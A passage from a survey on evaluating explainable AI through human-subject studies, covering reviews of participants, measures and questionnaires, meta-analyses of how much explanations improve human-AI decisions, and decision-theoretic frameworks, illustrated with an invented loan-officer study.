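Researchers can reduce the confusion between the model's errors and the explanation's by giving two groups different explanations of the same outputs. Because both groups see the same model errors, the model cannot account for a difference between them. The result still depends on what the researcher measures. If the model has a fault, participants may give a faithful explanation a low rating because it looks strange, but that explanation should help them if their task is to find the fault.

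Poor replication is a serious criticism of existing human studies, but it also applies to computed measures. For example, the deletion test can rank methods differently depending on the value that replaces a removed feature. Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal for shared collections of real tasks would make human studies easier to compare. The objection about online platforms is a reason to pay participants properly or recruit them elsewhere.

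The two sides mostly agree on timing. Even Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, who want more intensive human evaluation so that research has "real-world impact", accept computed measures early on, as do Doshi-Velez and Kim. It is harder to decide when the early stage ends. Most of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed propose a new method. If every new method counts as immature, most of the literature is exempt from human evaluation, and researchers can move on to the next method before they have to test the last one on people.

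Moshkovitz and colleagues also argue against continuing to invent methods and letting standards emerge later, as happened in deep learning. They say deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because anyone could see predictions getting more accurate, while research on explanations has none. This weakens the argument for protecting young ideas, since nobody can tell which ideas deserve protection without some test of usefulness.

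They want to keep computed measures and add studies of whether explanations help with particular tasks, such as debugging or auditing, using methods that range from interviews to controlled experiments. In their view, an explanation must in most cases be faithful, but a faithful one may still be too coarse to be useful. They do not directly address the complaint that participants prefer simple explanations, though measuring performance on a task partly addresses it.

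These objections all concern how researchers should evaluate explanations, and none is a good reason for a survey to leave out existing human studies. If participants' ratings are misleading, readers need to know which published results depend on them.

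## What do reviews of human-subject studies cover?

While general surveys mostly catalogue explanation methods, reviews of human-subject studies catalogue experiments, recording who took part, what the participants had to do, what the researchers compared the explanation with, and what they measured. Two experiments on the same method can differ in all of these and reach opposite results.

### Matching measures to users and goals

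Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, pair the goals of an explanation with ways to measure whether it achieves them. They reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, visualisation and human-computer interaction, found eight goals, and assigned them to three groups of users:

| User group | In the loan example | Goals |
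|---|---|---|
| AI novices | The applicant | Understanding how the system works, trusting and relying on it, noticing bias, knowing how it uses personal data |
| Data experts | A credit analyst | Inspecting a model, tuning or choosing one |
| AI experts | The network's developers | Interpreting the model, debugging it |

They then describe five kinds of measure:

- Mental model, meaning the user's own picture of how the system works. Researchers interview users, ask them to rate their understanding, or have them predict the model's outputs or failures.
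- Usefulness and satisfaction. Researchers mostly use questionnaires and interviews, but some record how long people take or how much mental effort they need.
- Trust and reliance. Researchers ask for opinions or count how often users comply with the system.
- Human-AI task performance, meaning how well the person and the system do together.
- Computed measures, such as faithfulness, which need no participants.

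Mohseni and colleagues' main table covers 42 papers. Studies of novices use all four of the measures that require human participants, while studies of data experts mostly measure task performance. For AI experts, papers on interpreting models rely mainly on computed measures, but papers on debugging tools measure how useful the tools are and how well people perform with them.

This pairing describes what researchers had done by then, which is not always what they should do. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) extend the framework in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*. They object that data experts and AI experts also have feelings and limited attention, so researchers should measure more than technical performance with these groups too. They add three goals for novices (responsible use, acceptance and user experience) and two for data experts (collaboration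 with the AI, and better performance by both the system and its user). They took these goals from published studies and acknowledge that they may matter more to developers than to users.

The groups are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Mohseni and colleagues' data experts include specialists who use machine learning to make decisions, so a loan officer who uses the network's recommendations would be one. Mangold and colleagues class most such specialists, including doctors, as AI novices.

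Chromik and Schüßler's 2020 taxonomy also covers evaluations that involve people. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) used it as one basis for the form they filled in for each study they reviewed in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*. The form records the number and type of participants, the conditions compared, the property measured, how it was measured, the result, and whether the study was between-subjects (each participant saw only one condition) or within-subjects (each participant saw all of them).

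### What the later reviews include

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) covers 97 papers published over the previous five years at nine conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. Its search terms included "user study" and "participant", which the Scopus search behind the 0.7% figure left out. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 papers. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 articles on systems such as search engines and recommenders.

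| Review | Covers | Leaves out | Groups of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | 97 papers | Other conferences and all journals | Trust, understanding, usability, team performance |
| Kim and colleagues | 73 papers with 77 studies | Image data, robots, chatbots, and studies with only one condition | The explanation in use, working with the system, results |
| Mangold and colleagues | 65 papers | Papers that do not say clearly what they measured | Feelings, thinking, usability, interpretability, the explanation, the user |
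| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 papers on health care | Simulated AI, and participants without relevant knowledge | Properties of the user, the situation, the system, the explanation and the interaction |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 articles with 121 studies | Papers with no real users | Accuracy and quality, presentation, usability, experience, ethics, use of the explanation |

The exclusions affect what each review can show. Kim and colleagues kept only studies that compared at least two conditions, so their review can't show how many studies lack a comparison. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues rejected 18 health-care papers because the participants were unsuitable, such as people with no medical background assessing a system that predicts breast cancer. They rejected another 19 for missing important details of the study. The health-care literature as a whole is therefore weaker than the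 82 papers they kept.

Kim and colleagues (not the group that developed TCAV) found 30 components of a "meaningful" explanation. Eleven concern how users experience the explanation, such as whether they find it understandable, sufficient or actionable. Seventeen concern working with the AI system, such as whether the explanation increases trust, gives users a sense of control or reduces mental effort. The other two are better task performance and new insights.

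These 30 components are properties that researchers chose to measure, and no experiment has shown that a good explanation needs all of them. Some, such as greater trust in the system, are undesirable when the system is unreliable. Kim and colleagues leave out faithfulness because they think developers should check it before users see the explanation.

Trust in the system is the component measured most often, in 46 of the 77 studies, followed by understanding of the system (31), satisfaction with the explanation (22) and task performance (20). Kim and colleagues caution that their search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which would favour the first two. But Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched for neither word and still found understanding (33 papers) and trust (about 30) well ahead of satisfaction (11). The emphasis on trust and understanding is therefore probably real, at least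 in health care.

### Who takes part

In 33 of the 77 studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed (43%), the participants were not the people the system was for. Most were lay people from online recruitment platforms. Studies with expert users, such as doctors or teachers, were much smaller:

| Participants | Studies | Average number per study | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert users of the system | 26 | 24 | 2 to 124 |
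| Lay users of the system | 18 | 141 | 11 to 500 |
| People who would not use it | 33 | 165 | 5 to 1,343 |

Researchers often have to choose between testing many lay people and testing a few of the experts the explanations are meant for. The choice affects results because the two groups use explanations differently. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved novices' performance but made experts' worse.

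Differences among experts are harder to predict. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe one study in which senior doctors outperformed junior ones and another that found no difference. In a third, the most experienced doctors gained the most when explanations accompanied the AI's advice, and the least experienced lost the most. Reporting only the average across all doctors would hide such a pattern.

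Small samples are a serious problem in health care studies. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of these acknowledged this as a limitation. A study that splits 16 people into two groups of eight has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, the size in the earlier example of loan officers, a study would need about 250 people in each group.

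Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend that researchers who can recruit only a few clinicians interview them in depth instead of testing a hypothesis. This makes sense for finding out why a display confuses people, but interviews with ten doctors cannot show how much an explanation improves diagnosis.

Some groups rarely appear in the studies. Only three of the 82 health-care papers studied how people with a particular condition used explanations. Mangold and colleagues found no studies with AI experts, although many explanation methods are mainly useful to developers. Their search required words such as "trust", "engagement" or "cognitive load", so it may have missed studies of debugging tools.

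Many papers do not describe their participants well enough for a reader to judge who the results apply to. Of the 121 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 61 did not report participants' ages, and only 34 reported how much participants knew about AI. Rong and colleagues point out that in a study of loan explanations, computer science students are a poor substitute for bank customers because the students may already know how explanation methods work.

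### Tasks and questions

The table below shows the main instruments. The satisfaction and trust items come from studies covered by Zhang and colleagues and by Rong and colleagues. The tasks apply the other instruments to the loan example.

| Instrument | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | "Will the network approve this applicant?" | Whether people can predict the model |
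| Failure prediction | "Is the network's decision about this applicant wrong?" | Whether people can spot its mistakes |
| Satisfaction scale | "I was satisfied with the explanations," rated from 1 to 5 | Opinion of the explanation |
| Trust scale | "I trust the system's recommendation," rated from 1 to 5 | Reported trust |
| Reliance | Decide on applications with the network's advice, which is sometimes wrong | Whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice |
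| Task accuracy and time | Decide on 20 applications | Correct decisions, and minutes taken |

Forward simulation needs careful design because some explanations reveal the answer. With SHAP scores, for example, a participant who knows the base value can add the scores to it and get the network's output without understanding how the network works. Researchers can avoid this by showing explanations for practice applications, then testing participants on new applications without explanations.

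The choice of task can also change the result. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment in which a form of counterfactual simulation revealed differences between explanations, but forward simulation did not. Critics consider forward simulation unrealistically difficult for image models, so some researchers instead ask participants which features the model uses.

Predicting when a model will fail is closer to what a loan officer needs. Mohseni and colleagues describe a game by Bansal and colleagues that paid participants according to their score. Players got worse at predicting the model's failures as the data and model became more complicated, even though the task had only three dimensions.

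Asking people whether they understand is easier than testing them, but the answers are often wrong. Chromik and colleagues had participants rate their understanding of a model and then apply that understanding. Their ratings consistently fell afterwards because they had overestimated what they knew. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, a readable model improved participants' performance on tests of understanding without significantly changing how well they thought they understood it.

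Despite this, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that most health-care studies of understanding relied on participants' own reports. Some questionnaires even use opinions to measure simulatability, which is whether a person can reproduce what the model does. Zhang and colleagues quote the item "I believe that I could provide an explanation similar to the agent's explanation." Someone can agree with this and still fail at forward simulation.

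Researchers can also use questionnaires to ask people about things they cannot know. Zhang and colleagues list "accuracy and fidelity" among the measures that studies collect from users, and define it as how accurately the explanation mirrors the underlying model. But one of their example questions is whether the explanation represented the actual fault in an air-conditioning unit. An engineer can judge that, but the answer is about the equipment rather than the model's reasoning.

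### Problems with the scales

Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking that it measures what they intend, for instance by testing whether its items agree with each other and whether the scores relate to other measures as expected. Mangold and colleagues found that few studies of explanations used validated questionnaires:

| Property | Questionnaires | At least partly validated |
|---|---|---|
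| Trust | 28 | 4 |
| Ease of understanding the system | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |
| Transparency | 7 | 0 |

Validated scales exist. One is Hoffman and colleagues' explanation satisfaction scale, which originally had nine items on matters such as whether the explanation is sufficiently detailed and complete. Kim and colleagues found four studies that used it, but none kept its original form. Two used eight items, one used five, and the fourth did not report which it used. Three also changed the number of points on the rating scale, so the four studies' scores are hard to compare. Only 19 of the 73 papers in the review used a scale or framework that another reviewed paper also used.

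The wording of questions can also bias the answers. Many items are positive statements, such as "The explanations were helpful for me," so participants who tend to agree with any statement will give the explanation a high score. Including some negative statements can reduce this problem. Some items ask several things at once. One quoted by Zhang and colleagues reads "This explanation has misleading, contradictory, irrelevant information," and a participant who found the explanation irrelevant but accurate has no clear way to answer it. Rong and colleagues also warn that researchers can reveal the result they hope for through what they say or how they behave, and recommend writing a script for the session.

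They advise against measuring trust with a single question, because trust has several parts and people do not always act on the trust they report. In one study, participants said they trusted the model but did not follow its advice. In another, on medical advice, explanations made participants follow the advice more without significantly increasing the trust they reported.

A single agreement rate does not measure appropriate reliance, so researchers count agreement with right and wrong advice separately, as Rong and colleagues describe.

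Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues count only two of the 82 health-care papers as dealing with reliance, partly because they define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine. They classify studies of whether doctors changed their decisions after seeing an explanation as studies of "explanation power". Ten papers measured this kind of change or how often users agreed with the system. These papers come closer to the usual meaning of reliance, though an explanation that persuades a doctor to change a correct diagnosis also counts as powerful.

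### What the experiments found

Rong and colleagues compared results from studies with a control group that received no explanations. Explanations usually made people feel that they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding. Explanations increased trust in about half of the studies. They also had mixed effects on usability and on the performance of people working with AI, and seldom convinced people that a model was fair.

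Some of the variation comes from the setting. In a study of automated driving, explanations increased trust in a simulation but not with real footage. Other results depended on the type of explanation. Highlighting important words in a text helped people make more accurate decisions in several experiments. In one of these, showing similar examples did not help. One well-known study found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes.

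These counts of positive and non-positive results don't show how large the effects were, and estimating that takes a meta-analysis. A small study that missed a real benefit counts the same as a large one that found none. The results are also difficult to classify. Rong and colleagues' text lists the medical study with conflicting results on trust as positive, but their table lists it as mixed.

Lai and colleagues reviewed a related set of studies, in which people make decisions together with AI systems, only some of which give explanations. Rong and colleagues treat success at such tasks as one of several ways to evaluate an explanation. They set a high standard for success, requiring the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. A loan officer whose accuracy rises from 65% to 72% with the help of a network that is right 75% of the time would not meet this standard,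 because the bank would do better to follow the network every time.

Weak comparisons make many results hard to interpret. When a study compares only different kinds of explanation, one will usually do best, even if all are worse than no explanation. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend always including a group without explanations. They also suggest random explanations as a control, because people may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. If random feature scores increase trust as much as real ones, the increase is not due to the content of the real scores.

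Most studies also fail to check whether explanations are faithful before showing them to people. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 25 of the 82 health-care papers considered whether an explanation contained what users expected, but only one measured whether it gave the model's actual reasons. An experiment with an unfaithful explanation can show that people like the explanation or act on it, but not that they have learned anything true about the model.

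### A small study of the loan model

Suppose the bank wants to know whether feature scores help its loan officers make better decisions. A small study could look like this:

- Participants: 24 of the bank's loan officers, the average number in the studies with expert users that Kim and colleagues reviewed.
- Applications: 60 past applications for loans that the bank granted, including some whose borrowers defaulted. The bank knows who repaid, which it can't know for people it refused. The researcher divides them into three sets of 20. In each set, the network's recommendation is right for 15 and wrong for five, which is close to the accuracy of the best models in FICO's contest.
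- Conditions: each officer decides on one set without the network, one with its recommendation alone, and one with its recommendation and the feature scores. The recommendation alone is the main control.
- Order: three conditions can come in six orders, so four officers get each order. The researcher also varies which set goes with which condition, in case one set is easier.
- Main outcome: the number of correct decisions out of 20, with the feature scores and with the recommendation alone.
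- Other outcomes: how often the officers follow right and wrong recommendations, how long they take, and their answers to an unaltered satisfaction scale.

Before starting, the researcher tests whether the feature scores are faithful, tries the materials on two or three officers who will not take part, and registers the plan online. The plan specifies the main outcome and the rules for excluding data, which stops the researcher from measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the one that improved.

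Suppose the average results are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All recommendations followed | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The feature scores raised the officers' agreement with the network from 70% to 90% but didn't improve their decisions. The officers accepted two more right recommendations and two more wrong ones, so the scores made them more compliant without helping them tell good advice from bad. In both conditions, they did only as well as the network would have done alone. A study that measured only agreement would report that the scores increased trust, and the officers might well say that they found the scores helpful.

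The condition without the network would show whether the recommendation itself was useful. If the officers got 13 decisions right on their own, the recommendation helped them get two more right, and the feature scores added nothing.

With 24 officers, the study could miss a modest benefit. If the difference between an officer's two results has a standard deviation of three applications, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about 1.8 applications out of 20. Finding no significant improvement would not rule out a gain of one application in 20, which could be worth a lot to a bank that handles thousands. The past loans are also an imperfect sample because they leave out everyone the bank refused. Another limitation is that the officers know no real money is at stake.

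The results would apply to loan officers and not to the applicant. A study for her would recruit people who might apply for such a loan and randomly assign them to receive a refusal alone, a refusal with feature scores, or a refusal with counterfactuals. Participants would then say which of several changes would get the loan approved, and the researcher would check their answers by running the network on the changed applications. Some of the changes should be ones the counterfactuals do not mention, since otherwise participants who saw the counterfactuals could answer correctly by repeating them.

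## Do tests on people give different answers from computed measures?

Tests on people often give different answers from computed measures. Explanations with different computed scores can work equally well for people, and explanations that people like may not help them. A survey that covers only computed measures also leaves out how much explanations improve decisions, which is what a bank or hospital most needs to know. On average, people make much better decisions with an AI system's advice than without it, but adding an explanation improves their decisions only a little more.

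### How much do explanations improve decisions?

The answer depends on the comparison group, because only a comparison with AI advice alone isolates the effect of the explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compares people's decisions with no AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions and explanations. Participants chose between two options using real-world data. The AI's predictions tended to improve their decisions, but the explanations did not specifically do so.

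*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 papers. In all of them, participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, and separate groups received different kinds of support. The paper leaves out studies of forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output.

AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI, and by 0.09 compared with AI advice alone. If loan officers' scores on 20 applications had a standard deviation of four, the first effect would be worth about two more correct decisions and the second about a third of one. A study would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. The studies with expert users that Kim, Maathuis and Sent reviewed had 24 participants on average.

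Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated each study for this risk, which can come from problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. Compared with AI advice alone, the effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

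The type of explanation made no clear difference either. Compared with AI advice alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance. The estimates for examples and counterfactuals are imprecise, so one type could still be better. But a bank cannot yet use the distinctions that make up most survey taxonomies to choose an explanation that would help its staff. Haag suspects that how well the explanation fits the task matters more, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

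According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), an earlier and much smaller meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 44 studies from nine papers and found explanations more effective with text than with tabular data such as loan applications. Haag reports that it also found a small benefit from adding explanations to AI advice, but that the benefit was not statistically significant, probably because so few papers were available.

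Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, addressed a broader question. They collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. People with AI did better than people alone whether or not the system explained itself:

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Amount of evidence | Effect size (95% interval) |
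|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI advice with explanations, against no AI | About 4,589 participants | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Haag | AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 participants | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI and explanations, against people alone | 142 effect sizes | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI but no explanations, against people alone | 228 effect sizes | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

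The results in the last two rows mostly come from different experiments, so they are weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's second comparison. For example, researchers may have added explanations to harder tasks, which could hide a benefit. Still, both meta-analyses suggest that most of the improvement comes from the AI's advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, again with little difference between systems with and without explanations. Whether the people or the AI did better alone made a far bigger difference. The combination gained 0.46 standard deviations where people did better alone and lost 0.54 where the AI did. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For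 spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They conclude that researchers might emphasize explanations less. That is reasonable advice for choosing what to study next, but the average effect can be near zero when some explanations help and others do harm.

### Two experiments in which explanations helped

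Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found that adding heatmaps to AI advice brought much larger benefits over the advice alone. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas that contributed to the score.

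Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion:

| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

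Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to people following the AI more often when it was right and overruling it more often when it was wrong. But only the factory workers overruled it more often when it was wrong, and this contributed little to their improvement. The AI's published accuracy rates imply that it was wrong on just five images in each experiment, so the heatmaps led the average factory worker to follow about ten more correct predictions but catch only about half a mistake more. The radiologists followed about four more correct predictions on average and caught slightly fewer mistakes. They found no more lesions with the heatmaps, but raised fewer false alarms.

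The people who saw only the score ignored a lot of good advice. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% in radiology, so they would have done better in both settings by accepting all its predictions. People who saw heatmaps did slightly better than the AI in both settings. The benefit of heatmaps was so large partly because people without them ignored so much good advice. The opposite problem, accepting too much bad advice, could hardly have shown up with only five wrong predictions.

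People could also check the heatmaps quickly by eye. A worker with about ten seconds per image could compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless board and see whether a component was missing. A loan officer cannot tell whether an explanation such as "income −0.12" is right just by looking at it.

Senoner and colleagues emphasise that, unlike much earlier research, they used real tasks and experienced participants. This makes the results more relevant to factories and hospitals, but it may not be why the explanations worked. When they repeated the factory task with non-experts recruited online, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers.

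Participants were not told how accurate the AI was. If they had known it was right on 195 of the 200 images, they might have trusted it more even without heatmaps, so it would have been useful to include a comparison group that was given this information.

### When ratings and simplified tasks mislead

Tests on people can also use poor substitutes for the outcome that matters. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned against judging explanations by what people think of them or by how well people can predict the AI's output. According to a later paper on satisfaction ratings, they argued that neither is a good predictor of how well explanations help people and AI work together, so researchers should measure how well people and AI perform together.

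Two studies from 2021 show how the substitutes can fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted the outputs of a simple, transparent model better than those of a black box, but were worse at noticing its large mistakes. A researcher who tested only forward simulation would have recommended the transparent model. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Agreement with the AI is therefore also a poor substitute, as in the invented study of loan officers.

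Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested satisfaction ratings by including explanations designed to be useless. They call these placebic explanations, a term from a 1978 psychology experiment on excuses that sound like reasons but contain no information. The 189 participants had to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. They practised on ten scenarios, then took a test on ten more without help.

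After each practice answer, everyone saw the best age to file. One group of 63 got nothing else. A second group also got placebic explanations, such as a statement that filing at 70 would bring the person the most benefits in the long run. A third group also got what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations, which gave a reason that people could apply to other cases. In the same scenario, the reason was that someone who will live a long time should file later to get higher monthly payments.

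| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice, in years | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given placebic ones, but the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent was equal to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A satisfaction survey would not have shown which explanations taught people something.

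There is weaker evidence that actionable explanations are better than none. People given actionable explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than people given no explanations, but the difference in average error could have been due to chance.

People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who thought the explanations had helped them understand (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with error. Shymanski and colleagues think people gave higher ratings because they had done well, regardless of the explanation. If so, the ratings give some indication of who learned the task but are a poor way to choose between explanations.

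The researchers wrote the explanations in this study by hand, describing how the pension rules work, rather than generating them with a method such as SHAP. The experiment therefore tests satisfaction ratings, not current explanation methods.

### How much could an explanation help?

An experiment that finds no benefit from an explanation may have tested a bad explanation, or a task in which no explanation could have helped. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to tell these cases apart using decision theory, which compares choices by their expected results. Researchers can do part of this analysis before running the experiment.

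The first step is to specify the decision: the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, and a score for each outcome. The next is to imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every piece of available information relates to that fact. This decision-maker's score is an upper limit on what anyone could achieve with the same information.

Explanations such as feature scores are calculated from the application and the network's output, so they add no information about the applicant beyond what those two contain. Guo and colleagues prove that adding such an explanation cannot raise an ideal decision-maker's score.

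Real people do not use information perfectly, so explanations can still help them. An explanation may tell them something they could not have worked out for themselves, or point out information they had but did not use. It cannot help by pointing out information they already use fully in their decisions.

In an invented example, a bank has 100 past applications and knows who repaid. The network recommends approving 60 applicants, of whom 54 repaid, and refusing 40, of whom 14 repaid. Ten of the refused applicants have a letter on file saying that illness caused a missed payment, and eight of those ten repaid. The network cannot read the letters. The officers can, but they never open them and always follow the network.

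- With no information about individual applicants, the best policy is to approve everyone, which is right for 54 + 14 = 68.
- Following the network is right for the 54 who were approved and repaid and the 26 who were refused and would have been a loss, which makes 80.
- An ideal decision-maker would also approve the ten people with letters. That is right for 54 + 8 + 24 = 86.

Guo and colleagues define three values, which in this case are:

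| Value | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Ideal score with all the information, minus the best score with none | 86 − 68 = 18 |
| Human-complementary value | Ideal score, minus the best score obtainable from the officers' existing decisions | 86 − 80 = 6 |
| Behavioural value | Officers' actual score with explanations, minus their score without | Needs an experiment |

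The explanation "refused because of a missed payment" contains no new fact about the applicant, but it might prompt an officer to open the letter. This could lead to at most six more correct decisions. If officers with explanations got 82 decisions right in an experiment, the explanations would have led to two of those six.

If the officers at another bank already read every letter and used it well, they would score 86 without explanations. The human-complementary value would be zero, and even a perfectly faithful explanation could not improve their decisions. That bank could find this out by testing its officers without explanations, which would save the cost of the full experiment.

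The calculation of the second value gives the officers' decisions to an ideal decision-maker, who would correct a consistent mistake such as always doing the opposite of what the evidence suggests. Real officers might make poorer use of what they know, which leaves explanations more room to help. The Siemens workers, for instance, could have done better just by overruling the AI less often.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. People were bad at this without help, and explanations raised their accuracy:

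| Explanation | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Two similar reviews | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Words highlighted at random | 7 (3 to 10) |

The random highlighting, a control of the kind Rong and colleagues recommend, produced most of the benefit. The choice of words therefore accounted for perhaps three points of LIME's ten-point gain, and even that is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

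In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of the four types of explanation changed accuracy by more than about two points. Guo and colleagues calculate that the explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's decisions, and say that their method would have predicted the disappointing result. But they made this calculation after the results were known. A more convincing test would be to publish predictions for several new experiments in advance.

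The approach has other limits. The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given decision, so it can identify a promising task but not the best explanation method. Guo and colleagues also calculate how much information each explanation contains by itself, but they warn that the resulting ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice. To use the approach, a bank needs past cases with known outcomes and an agreed score for each type of mistake. The approach suits loan officers better than the refused applicant, who wants to understand or contest a decision the bank has already made.

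Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a related framework in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. It separates two reasons why people use AI advice badly: following it too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an officer and the network disagree about 20 applications. The network is right about 12 of them, and the files contain enough information to tell which. An officer who always follows the network follows it too often and gets 12 right. Another officer follows it 12 times, the ideal number, but the network is right in only eight of those cases. That officer is right in four of the other eight, and so also gets 12 right.

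Both officers make eight fewer correct decisions than the ideal, but for different reasons. The first relies on the network too much, and the second can't tell its good advice from its bad. Telling people how accurate the AI is might correct how much they rely on it overall. Explanations might help the second officer, as might better incentives or a design that makes people think before they accept advice. A study that reports only the number of correct decisions would not distinguish the two officers.

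### Do computed scores predict how people perform?

If computed scores reliably predicted how well explanations work for people, surveys could leave out most user studies without losing much. Researchers have looked for a link between the two by comparing existing explanation methods and by deliberately making explanations worse.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had people classify photographs with the help of an AI system and its heatmaps. The heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. The heatmaps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together.

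*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar studies. Colin and colleagues tested how well people could predict a model's output, a task called forward simulation, on several sets of images. They found no clear link between people's performance and measures of the explanations' correctness, and on some sets people did worse with the more correct explanations. Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods using computed measures, tasks and people's own ratings, and the best method depended on which of these was used.

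These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of correctness, because the methods also differ in how detailed, cluttered or familiar their heatmaps look. A correct heatmap might do badly because it is harder to read. Participants can also recognise a bird or a dog without an explanation, which makes differences between explanations harder to detect.

Baer and colleagues found three experiments that directly varied the correctness of explanations, with tasks on bird species, architectural styles and logic puzzles. Clearly wrong explanations led to worse decisions. But these experiments compared only right and wrong explanations, while a computed score can take any value in between.

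Baer and colleagues therefore created a task in which they could set correctness exactly. Their 200 participants saw line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, using a pattern in one part of each chart. The explanation was a highlighted region that overlapped with the part the AI had used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. The charts had no everyday meaning, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. They practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

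Participants predicted the AI less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it is not evidence that the two are equally good. Worse explanations reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

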